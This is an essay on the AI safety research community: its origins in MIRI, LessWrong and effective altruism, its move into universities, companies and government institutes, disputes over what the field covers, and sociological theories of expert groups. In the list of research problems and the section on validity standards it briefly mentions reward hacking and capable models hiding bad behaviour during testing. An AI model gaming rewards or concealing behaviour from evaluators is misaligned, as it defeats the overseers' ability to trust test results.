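# The AI safety research community: who its members are, what credentials they hold, and how they deal with companies and governments

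## What the AI safety research community is and how it formed

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of the people who do it are especially concerned with catastrophic harm, including existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of their technical work concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Others test new models for dangerous capabilities, study how models compute their answers, or draft rules for the companies that build them.

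The field is about 25 years old, and most of its founders worked outside computer science departments. A self-taught writer set up its first institute in 2000. Over the following decade, philosophers in Oxford, readers of internet forums and members of a new philanthropic movement took up the subject. A number of university computer scientists joined around 2016, AI companies built safety teams, and governments opened their own institutes in 2023. These groups had different training and different goals.

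### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Warnings about thinking machines date back to the early years of computing. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that a machine that learns from experience might defy our wishes. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American with no university degree, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. ("Singularity" here means a hypothetical moment at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence.) Yudkowsky first aimed to speed AI up, but he came to fear that a system more intelligent than people could endanger them. From 2005 the institute, by then in Silicon Valley, worked on "friendly AI", meaning systems that would remain friendly to humans as they developed. It was still small in 2011, when its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In January 2013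 it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Yudkowsky drew people in mainly by writing. He published a long series of blog posts on how to reason well between 2006 and 2009, the year he created the forum LessWrong. The rationalist community grew around LessWrong and a few other blogs. Its members use probability theory and the psychology of bias to form truer beliefs and act on them more effectively. Many readers had a background in science or engineering and an interest in self-improvement, and they encountered the argument about dangerous AI alongside the lessons on reasoning. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit his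 writings with their decision to enter the field.

No one needed a degree to take part. Newcomers gained standing by posting arguments that other members thought were good, and part of the field still works this way. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a person must win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators do not consider a job in alignment enough, Transformer reports.

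### Philosophers and effective altruists

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the same worry in academic writing. In a 2003 paper he described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Once powerful enough, it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including what people need to live, though it has no malice toward them. In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković included a chapter by Yudkowsky in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience.

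In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out the usual steps of that argument. As AI systems grow more capable, they will act with more agency, taking long sequences of actions towards a goal without supervision. They will also tend to seek resources, because more resources help with almost any goal (philosophers call this "instrumental convergence"). Their goals will then probably conflict with human flourishing. As evidence, supporters cite experiments in which systems trained by reward learned to pursue something other than what their designers intended. The philosophers who took up this work wanted to know whether the argument was sound and how much weight to give such an uncertain danger.

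Effective altruism offered a way to judge how much weight AI risk deserved. The movement, which took its name in 2011 and whose leading figures include the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, tries to use evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good with given resources. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how the movement's organizations rank causes by the size of a problem, the chance of making progress on it, and how little others already spend on it. In the early years this ranking favoured malaria nets and deworming pills, but many of the organizations later moved their attention to AI.

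Longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority, connected the two. Its supporters and critics differ in how strongly they state it. Taillandier and colleagues take it to mean that the welfare of future people should weigh significantly more than it now does when resources are shared out. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a critical guide from a European advocacy group, defines it as the view that far-future effects should dominate present concerns. The argument for the stronger version values a safety project by multiplying the reduction it brings in the probability of extinction by the number of future lives at stake. In a passage quoted by global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, Bostrom valued a reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives.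 A reduction of 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10²⁰ lives only if the expected future population is about 10⁴⁰. Anyone who doubts that number has little reason to accept the conclusion, and some effective altruists do doubt it. One of them, a donor to malaria charities, told Taillandier and colleagues that the large expected values were "kind of like magic numbers".

The movement's recruits differed from the early forum writers. Surveys that Taillandier and colleagues cite found that members were mostly aged 25 to 34, male, white and on the political left or centre left. More than 90 per cent had a higher-education degree, and a fifth had attended one of the world's top 20 universities. Members often had no credentials in the subject they had chosen, however. One interviewee said that no leading advocate of a cause had a professional background in it, and concluded that "everybody is self-taught". The movement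 also brought money, mainly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, hold that the communities around effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have since merged into one, with common values and ways of producing knowledge. Harsher critics, including Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, connect the field to a second wave of eugenics by way of transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts their account. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls the effective altruism movement a Trojan horse for transhumanist aims. These accounts trace ideas, leaders and funders, which do overlap with transhumanism. The Singularity Institute's first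 public summit in 2006, for example, drew press coverage as a transhumanist event. The accounts are much weaker evidence of what a machine-learning graduate who joined the field in 2020 believes.

### Computer science enters, 2016

Most academics kept their distance from AI safety for a long time. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they regarded alignment as "very fringe", and another researcher compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened a Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016, which mattered because so many academics were wary of the field.

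Open Philanthropy provided most of the funding for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. One reason it gave, in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), was that an academic centre could help establish AI safety research as a field. It had also looked for a respected advocate. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quotes its judgement that Stuart Russell was more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of. Russell's collaborators were a psychologist and computer science professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. He announced that he would look for doctoral students and postdocs to train.

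This group wanted a technical method. Russell thought that letting designers write human values into a machine "would probably be a disaster", he said in a statement quoted in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots*. He thought the machine should learn them by observing people. In the centre's best-known formulation, a human and a robot play a game as partners. Both score according to the human's preferences, but only the human knows them, so the robot does best by watching and learning. In a follow-up paper, Russell and his colleagues showed that such a robot may let a person switch it off because it is unsure what the person wants and can learn about this from the decision to press the switch.

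In the same year Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They listed five problems that a machine-learning researcher could study with ordinary experiments:

- **Negative side effects:** a system damages things that its goal does not mention.
- **Reward hacking:** it finds a way to score well without doing the task.
- **Scalable oversight:** people cannot check everything it does, and it must still behave.
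- **Safe exploration:** it has to try new actions without causing a disaster.
- **Distributional shift:** it meets situations unlike those in its training.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats this agenda as the point where Bostrom and Yudkowsky's concerns became a technical programme. Researchers could now work on AI safety and publish at the usual conferences without holding any view on human extinction. The community was still growing slowly inside universities. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes a "nascent" community that had no independent conference and met at workshops attached to the large machine-learning meetings.

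### Companies and governments

From the early 2010s, researchers interested in alignment worked at AI companies as an alternative to universities, first at DeepMind in London and later at OpenAI in San Francisco. There they had more computing power and more time for research than academics had. In 2018 DeepMind's safety team published its own division of the subject into specification (giving a system the right purpose), robustness (keeping it safe under disturbance) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). Amodei went from Google to OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff.

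The people who joined these teams were mostly machine-learning researchers and engineers who wanted access to the most capable models, which is hard to get elsewhere. According to the magazine Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took hundreds of millions of dollars and more than 100,000 specialized processors. Krueger told the magazine that work without access to such models feels less relevant to some researchers. As a result, many safety researchers are now paid by companies whose products they regard as dangerous.

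Governments were the last to get involved. In the spring of 2023, advocates of AI safety published open letters that called for a pause in AI research and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Thousands of researchers signed, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). That November the British government held an international AI Safety Summit, at which the United Kingdom and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institutes brought AI safety work to civil servants, who wanted technical knowledge that did not depend on the companies' word. Some existing members of the community also took government jobs. Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and by 2025 was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to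 the American institute.

By 2023, MIRI's leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and they turned from technical research towards campaigning publicly for an international agreement to halt development.

### Where members work now

The best-known corporate employers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the few "frontier companies" that build the most capable models. Among the nonprofits, METR tests what these models can do, while Apollo Research, Redwood Research and FAR.AI do technical research. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists the Alignment Research Center and Russell's centre among the institutes open to newcomers, and names two programmes, MATS and SPAR, that pair beginners with a mentor for a first project. University researchers work mostly in computer science departments. The best-known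 government bodies are the US centre and the UK's AI Security Institute. The British institute also makes grants to outside researchers, as do Coefficient Giving and several smaller funds.

Staff move easily among these organizations. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and it has hired from effective altruist funding and careers organizations. Transformer, which itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, describes the field as concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where colleagues, funders, friends and partners are often the same people.

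### The dispute over what AI safety covers

The people described so far are those usually called AI safety researchers. Many others work to prevent harm from AI but are seldom called that, in particular the AI ethics community, whose members study present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that excluding them is a mistake. They defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition is broad, but it excludes work with other purposes, such as examining whether a company's power is legitimate or seeking justice for someone an algorithm has already wronged.

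The two philosophers think most people in the field would probably accept this definition if asked, but many use a narrower one in practice. MIRI, the AI Alignment Forum and a widely read introduction by the researcher Richard Ngo all justify the need for the field by citing the danger that future systems will escape human control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the Catastrophic Conception. A third group of writers treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in aircraft or chemical plants and estimates their likelihood. This is the Engineering Conception. The evidence consists of mission statements and influential texts, so it shows that the narrow usage is common in prominent places but not what share of researchers follow it.

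One argument for the broad definition is that research on interpretability, or on a model's resistance to attack, studies existing systems and applies whatever kind of harm is at issue. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so a definition that includes only one of these problems divides a single subject. The engineering definition also has a problem, because it would exclude the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

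The other part is about consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In one, funders and officials choose projects and experts solely by how much harm they are expected to prevent. In the other two, they first discard work that does not concern future catastrophe or does not look like engineering. Any such filter will exclude some useful work. It also rewards how research is described, because if two teams run the same experiment, only the team that adds a paragraph about future systems will pass as doing safety research. Companies can also advertise their concern about distant dangers while resisting rules about present ones.

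Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophe. They say work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they doubt that it would. The reply is fair, but their comparison assumes a community that can judge the merits of every project, and such a community would by definition do better than any other. Real funders need rough rules, and specialists are useful. The choice of definition also doesn't settle what to work on, because a longtermist who accepts Bostrom's multiplication will put preventing extinction first under either definition.

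*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines the field through its published research. The researchers searched two large databases in November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and screened nearly 2,800 results down to 383. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, a familiar problem in reliability engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field is far wider than existential risk. This result partly reflects their search terms, which included "robust" and "align" as well as "safe" and so will have caught papers by people who never thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. They also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the narrower community's discussion takes place. The review is therefore good evidence that safety work is broad, but weak evidence of who identifies with the field.

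Applied to individuals, the three definitions produce different membership lists:

| Researcher | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher who asks whether advanced AI would seek power | Member | Member | Not a member |
| Computer scientist who defends image classifiers against attack | Member | Only if the work bears on future catastrophe | Member |
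| Researcher who measures racial bias in face recognition | Member | Not a member | Only if the method is a form of hazard analysis |
| Lawyer who drafts licensing rules for very large models | Member | Member, if the aim is to avert catastrophe | Not a member |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the choice has practical effects, because the boundary of a discipline determines who reads and works with whom, and whom officials regard as its experts. A minister who wants advice on "AI safety" in the narrow sense will not invite a researcher who measures bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want both kinds of researcher to publish in the same venues and advise on the same policies, and they want companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The boundary has already shifted a little. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the safety field has responded to its critics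 by taking in more work on governance and on the wider systems in which people use AI.

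## What the sociology of experts predicts

Arguments over who counts as an expert, and whose advice officials should take, are much older than AI. Social scientists have studied them among chemists, anatomists, doctors and arms-control analysts, and have developed theories of how experts form groups, gain influence and fall out with the people who pay them. Six of these theories bear on AI safety researchers, but none was developed with AI safety in mind, so they may fit it badly. It therefore helps to decide in advance what evidence would count against each one.

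### Haas on epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas wanted to know how governments decide what they want when a problem is too technical for ministers to understand. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal International Organization, gave much of the credit to "epistemic communities". An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

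- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and therefore about which policies would help
- standards for deciding whether a claim is valid
- a common policy aim

Officials often keep to their habits until a crisis makes them realize that they cannot foresee the results of their choices, and then they turn to specialists. The specialists tell them which causes matter and which options will not work, and sometimes change how they see the state's interests. If some specialists take posts in ministries and international bodies, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis. Officials may also want expert advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Haas thought that experts hired for these reasons could still move policy towards goals the officials had not intended.

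Haas studied the experts' influence and made no claim that they were right. He held that a community's consensus can be wrong. To measure that influence, he and his co-authors studied cases such as whaling, nuclear arms control and the ozone layer. They compared a country's policy before and after experts became active, and compared countries with active experts to countries without them.

The same method would work for AI. If Haas is right, governments that hired members of the safety community after the alarm of 2023 should describe the danger in the community's terms and keep doing so once the alarm has faded. His theory would look weaker if governments without such advisers adopted the same policies, or if governments with such advisers dropped the policies as soon as a new minister arrived.

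### Testing the community against Haas's criteria

Haas's definition starts with recognized expertise. Early writers on AI safety had little of it, and many were self-taught. That alone does not exclude them, because Haas allowed for members from any discipline or profession with a strong enough claim to knowledge that society values. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, noted that most later research applied the idea only to groups of scientists. Haas still thought that a community gains access to government through its professional training and prestige. AI safety acquired more of both when computer science professors joined and governments hired its members to test models.

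Nearly everyone in the field wants to prevent serious harm from AI, but so do most people outside it. Haas's criterion requires shared values specific enough to make members act together. Longtermism does this for the people who hold it, but machine-learning researchers could join the field after 2016 without being longtermists. The criterion therefore fits the older core around effective altruism and LessWrong fairly well and the wider field loosely.

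Members also agree that training can give a system goals its designers did not intend, and that this becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. But Haas wanted causal beliefs that connect policies to their results, and members disagree about those. MIRI's leaders think the policy that would help is halting development. Doing safety research at a frontier company makes most sense if better techniques can make continued development safe enough. Both camps can accept the same account of how a system acquires bad goals but disagree about how hard this is to prevent. Ozone chemists could agree more easily because they could measure the damage to the ozone layer, whereas the catastrophe that AI safety researchers most want to prevent has not happened.

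The community fits these predictions least well on standards of validity. Philosophers in the field judge an argument by its steps, forum writers often by whether other members find it persuasive, and machine-learning researchers by experiment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes a special difficulty for the experimenters. Ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, but alignment research has to show what a system will not do, even when someone tries to make it misbehave. A score of 99.9 per cent on a safety test matters less than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed. A capable model may also hide bad behaviour during testing, so a pass can be misleading.

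Navaie thinks the field lacks standards strict enough for this task, and proposes a code of eight principles. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations substantively and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share that cite such checks could still be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also coded all the papers alone, and new papers can rarely cite replications because these take time to carry out. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of how often others check alignment results. The proposal itself is better evidence on whether the field meets Haas's criterion, because a field that already agreed on its standards of proof would have less need of a new code.

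As for a common policy aim, members can agree on more safety research and on testing powerful models before release, but they disagree on whether companies should keep building such models, the largest policy question they face. This disagreement need not rule them out. Adler (1992) found in *The emergence of cooperation* that the American experts who shaped international thinking on nuclear arms control were several factions with enough common ground to stand together against their rivals.

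The AI safety community looks more like Adler's factions than a body of scientists with one theory and one remedy. Haas also distinguished epistemic communities, whose members share both values and causal beliefs, from professions, whose members share only the causal beliefs, and social movements, whose members share only the values. The core around effective altruism comes close to an epistemic community. The much larger group that publishes on robustness or reward hacking is closer to a profession or discipline, because its members can share methods without sharing values.

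Haas also distinguished these groups by how they would respond if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. This is hard to check because Haas also expected members of an epistemic community to argue over new evidence and refine their views, and a refinement can look like an excuse to an outsider. He added that ties among members provide moral support for unpopular beliefs and discourage people from recanting them. The AI safety community is closely knit, so its members may be slow to withdraw even if the evidence turns against them. The strongest sign of an interest group would be members who had privately lowered their estimates of the danger but still demanded the same policies.

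### Knorr Cetina on epistemic cultures

A group can share standards of proof without sharing a policy aim. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina observed a molecular biology laboratory and a high-energy physics laboratory, and her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures* describes their very different ways of producing knowledge. The physicists worked in huge teams around a single detector and spent much of their time studying its errors. The biologists worked in small groups and relied on skill at the bench. When a procedure failed, they tended to vary it until it worked instead of finding out why it had failed. An epistemic culture is the set of instruments, routines and social arrangements through which a field creates knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge, and newcomers absorb it by doing the work.

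In AI safety, the routines include forecasts with numerical probabilities, thought experiments about future systems, and tests that try to provoke a model into misbehaving. A growing number of newcomers have no tie to effective altruism or longtermism. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed 2023) points out that they still pass through institutions that those ideas shaped. Knorr Cetina's theory predicts that they will pick up the routines anyway, so that an engineer who has never read Bostrom will, after a few years in the field, find it natural to give a percentage for the chance of catastrophe.

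The theory would be in doubt if such engineers kept weighing evidence exactly as their former colleagues do. Comparing the two groups would not be enough to test the theory, because people who already like to reason in probabilities may be more likely to apply for the jobs. To rule out this selection effect, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they joined.

### Gieryn and Abbott on boundaries and jurisdiction

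Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists persuade the public that their work is science and their rivals' work is not, which he called boundary work. Scientists do this to extend their authority into new areas, shut out rivals, or protect their work from outside control, and they emphasize different characteristics of science depending on the purpose. For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as a matter of useful, observable facts when he argued against the clergy, but as pure theory when he argued against engineers. Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith, since both descriptions are accurate.

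One of Gieryn's cases concerns credentials. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the study of character from the shape of the skull. He told his audiences to observe nature and judge for themselves. His opponent William Hamilton challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts had already made up their minds, and compared himself to Galileo. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get a university chair. The British Association for the Advancement of Science also did not let him form a phrenological section.

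Like Combe's phrenology, AI safety was once treated as outside accepted science, but it has since gained professors, conference papers and a forum that selects its own members. The comparison is not evidence for or against the field's claims. Gieryn's theory explains how people draw the boundary of science, and experts rejected Galileo, who was right, as well as Combe.

Gieryn's case from 1982 is closer to the position of researchers inside AI companies. The Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific communication that might help the Soviet military, and a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences opposed most of the restrictions by separating science from technology. It argued that university science was basic research and had contributed very little to the leaks, which came mainly from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. Elsewhere in the same report, the panel linked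 science to technology when it wanted money, reminding legislators that America's technological lead depended on basic research and hinting that federal funding was too low.

Safety researchers at frontier companies can draw a similar line between safety work and "capabilities" work, which makes models more powerful. Gieryn's theory predicts that they will stress the difference when critics accuse them of speeding up a dangerous race. It also predicts that when they ask their employers for staff and computing power, they will point out that safer models are also better products. The theory would be wrong here if they drew the line in the same place for both audiences, even when this lost them resources.

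Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) argues that professions constantly compete for "jurisdiction", his term for recognized control over a kind of work. A profession wins new work by using its abstract knowledge to redefine a problem. In the United States, for example, people once took their personal unhappiness to the clergy, until neurologists and then psychiatrists redefined it as a medical problem and took over much of the work. Professions press their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. New technology often starts a new contest by creating work that no profession yet controls.

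Safety researchers compete with security engineers, auditors, lawyers and the AI ethics community for the work of testing AI models for dangerous behaviour. They have no licence or compulsory degree to keep others out, so their hold on this work is strongest inside a few companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Abbott's theory predicts that they will press for laws requiring the kinds of tests they know how to run, and will say that rival methods miss the real danger. They might do the same only because they believe the tests are necessary. Cases where belief and professional interest conflict can help distinguish these explanations, for instance when a law would reduce the danger but put auditors in charge. If safety researchers readily supported such laws, that would count against Abbott's theory.

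### Frickel and Gross on intellectual movements

Boundary work and jurisdiction explain how established experts defend their position better than they explain how a few outsiders gain one. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat a change of direction in scholarship as a kind of social movement. Such a movement has a fairly coherent programme for changing what a field studies or how. Colleagues dispute its central practices, and it depends on organized collective action and lasts for a limited time. It is always political, because a new programme shifts attention, jobs and money from some scholars to others.

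The first of Frickel and Gross's four propositions is that a movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with the direction of their field. The other three are that it is more likely to succeed if it has money, jobs and equipment, if it has places where members can meet possible recruits over a long period, and if members present their ideas in a way that suits the people they hope to persuade.

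The history of AI safety fits the propositions about success well. Open Philanthropy supplied money, groups in the Bay Area and London supplied meeting places, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated a philosophical worry as a set of experiments. The history fits the proposition about origins badly, because a man without a degree founded the first institute. The movement already had an institute, a forum and donors by 2014 to 2016, when Bostrom's book appeared and Russell opened his centre, so it is hard to defend the proposition by dating the movement from those years. A single exception cannot refute a claim about what is likely, but this one suggests that private donors can stand in for academic status in a movement's early years.

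The theory also predicts that recruitment will rise where funders pay for fellowships and local groups, and will depend much less on new arguments or experimental results. Records of jobs and grants could test this. If many researchers entered the field after a striking result or the release of a powerful model, including in places with no grants or groups, the theory would be wrong about the main cause of growth.

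Some people in the community already knew the theory. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview published by MIRI, the institute's executive director, Muehlhauser (2014), asked Frickel who might put such research to practical use. Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field, and likened the theory to a recipe that was still under development. He thought that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances, and that it is largely a mistake to believe the best new ideas drive science. If AI safety's "field-building" (its own term for recruiting, training and funding people) resembles the theory, imitation may be part of the reason, though one interview does not show that MIRI applied the theory.

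### Hirschman on exit, voice and loyalty

Many AI safety researchers are worried about their own organization. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of the choices open to people in that position. When an organization gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving and gives them more reason to speak up.

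Leaving and complaining can help or hinder each other. Managers listen more carefully to a critic who might leave. But if the people who care most leave first, those who remain complain less and the organization may decline further. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which could keep giving poor service because its dissatisfied customers moved their goods to lorries instead of fighting for improvements.

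He also considered organizations whose actions affect everyone, including those who have left. A parent who takes a child out of a bad state school still lives in a society that the school helps to shape. Similarly, a researcher who resigns from an AI company cannot escape the effects of its models. This gives the researcher a reason to stay and argue, and to keep criticizing the company if they do leave.

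In Hirschman's terms, a resignation is exit and an open letter is voice. His theory predicts that worried researchers will often stay longer than their worry alone would suggest, and that many who leave will speak out. Evidence that the most worried researchers mostly left in silence for better-paid jobs at a rival would count against the theory. Public cases cannot settle this, because they don't include people who leave quietly. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a confidentiality agreement or the prospect of losing valuable shares can keep a worried person quiet.

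### The atomic scientists of 1945 and 1946

The closest historical comparison is with the scientists who built the atomic bomb. By the spring of 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, had finished most of its wartime task, and its staff had time to think about what would follow. In June a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck sent a report to the War Department. Its members described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind, and they claimed no authority over national policy. They argued that the United States could not keep its advantage for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island.

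Other scientists on the project disagreed. The same month, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised. This was also boundary work, but it narrowed the scientists' authority. Haas observed that politics tends to decide the question when experts split into factions, as it did here.

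Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman. Seventy people in Chicago signed the version of 17 July. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility involved. The petition went through official channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

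The scientists had more success once the bomb was public knowledge. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to draft. It would have let military officers run atomic energy and would have imposed harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill at first, but many younger scientists did not. Groups from the project's sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, to oppose it. They lobbied in Washington, spoke to the press and backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Truman signed an amended version of McMahon's bill in August 1946. It put five civilian commissioners in charge, but it kept strict secrecy and gave the military a formal liaison committee. International control, which mattered more to many of the scientists, failed at the United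 Nations because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms.

Like the Chicago scientists, AI safety researchers at frontier companies are insiders who warn about their own work, and their claim to attention is that they know things outsiders do not. They also face the same choice between private advice, which officials or managers can ignore, and public campaigning, which may lose them access.

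Unlike the atomic scientists, AI researchers can leave to join a rival or start one. In 1945 one government controlled all American work on the bomb, and disclosing its secrets was a crime. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project, had no rival American project to join and no means of starting one. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which now competes with it. Hirschman treated exit mainly as a loss of staff or customers that pushes managers to improve. AI researchers who leave can also add another company to the race that worried them.

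Bomb scientists drew salaries and owned no part of what they built, but employees of AI companies often hold shares. Researchers at these companies may therefore have a financial interest in the work continuing, whether or not they call for a slowdown. The federation also needed only one act of Congress to settle who would control atomic energy in the United States, while AI researchers who want binding limits need governments to act on several private companies in more than one country.

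Finally, the atomic scientists organized in public after Hiroshima had shown beyond doubt that the bomb worked and what it did to a city. Senators who disagreed with them about military control still accepted their account of the weapon. AI safety researchers, by contrast, are asking governments to act before a catastrophe that many other experts do not expect.

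## Fieldwork, interviews and readings of the community's texts

Ahmed and colleagues applied Knorr Cetina's idea of an epistemic culture to AI safety in a study published in 2024, in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. They began the work at Princeton University in the spring of 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. At the time, Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, was giving large sums to effective altruist causes through the FTX Future Fund. The lead author, Shazeda Ahmed, had often met people from these circles as a graduate student at Berkeley. Hendrix (2024) interviewed her and the issue's editors in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. She recalled a tightly clustered community outside the mainstream, and said she had wanted to see how far the new money would increase its influence.

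The researchers therefore tracked the field's funding, starting with the Future Fund's grants, as Ahmed explained in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. According to Ahmed's summary of the project, they listed the research, fellowships, groups and institutions that funders in the field were paying for, and described what the money had produced. They also read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their links to longtermism and effective altruism.

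A sample drawn this way is almost bound to show close ties to effective altruism, because an effective altruist's fund chose the first grantees. Safety researchers who relied on a university salary or a company's research budget were less likely to appear in it. Knorr Cetina also watched scientists at work, whereas Ahmed and colleagues relied mainly on documents, so their study is better evidence of how the community recruits people and funds research than of its members' daily work. In its notice of a talk by Ahmed, Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, listed a companion project on the working practices of alignment researchers.

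### How people join and what counts as knowledge

Ahmed and colleagues found four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Each brings people in, and the participants in each have their own way of deciding which claims to accept.

Someone who has read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and wants to discuss it can easily find LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the Alignment Forum. From there many go on to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises effective altruists on careers and lists jobs by cause. It used to present AI safety as a neglected cause, arguing that everybody worked on AI ethics and nobody on existential risk. Ahmed told Overthink that so much money had since arrived that AI safety was no longer neglected. The recruits she and her colleagues came across had mostly studied computer science,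 engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, though some were philosophers. They had read the same few books by Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. On the forums, members judge research by commenting on it and building on it, usually quickly and without formal review.

Forecasting is a stricter test because predictions can be checked against results. Funders hire professional forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a benchmark. Ahmed reports that when a model reaches the score earlier than predicted, some people in the field take this as a sign that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and therefore as a reason to fund more safety work. But an early result shows only that the forecaster underestimated the speed of progress. Whether the more capable model is also more dangerous needs separate evidence, and a forecast of human extinction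 could never be confirmed, because no one would be alive to check it. Forecasts probably also help recruitment, since a near date makes a career change seem urgent.

In their papers, researchers monitor models for abilities that appear unexpectedly as the models grow, try to align them with human values, and make them robust against rare but massive failures, such as a crash of automated trading systems. They group privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic bias under the catch-all heading "systemic safety". This does not fit well with Ahmed's complaint that the idea of safety behind the British summit of 2023 ignored people whom faulty systems had denied state benefits, because at least some of the field's research covers harms of that kind.

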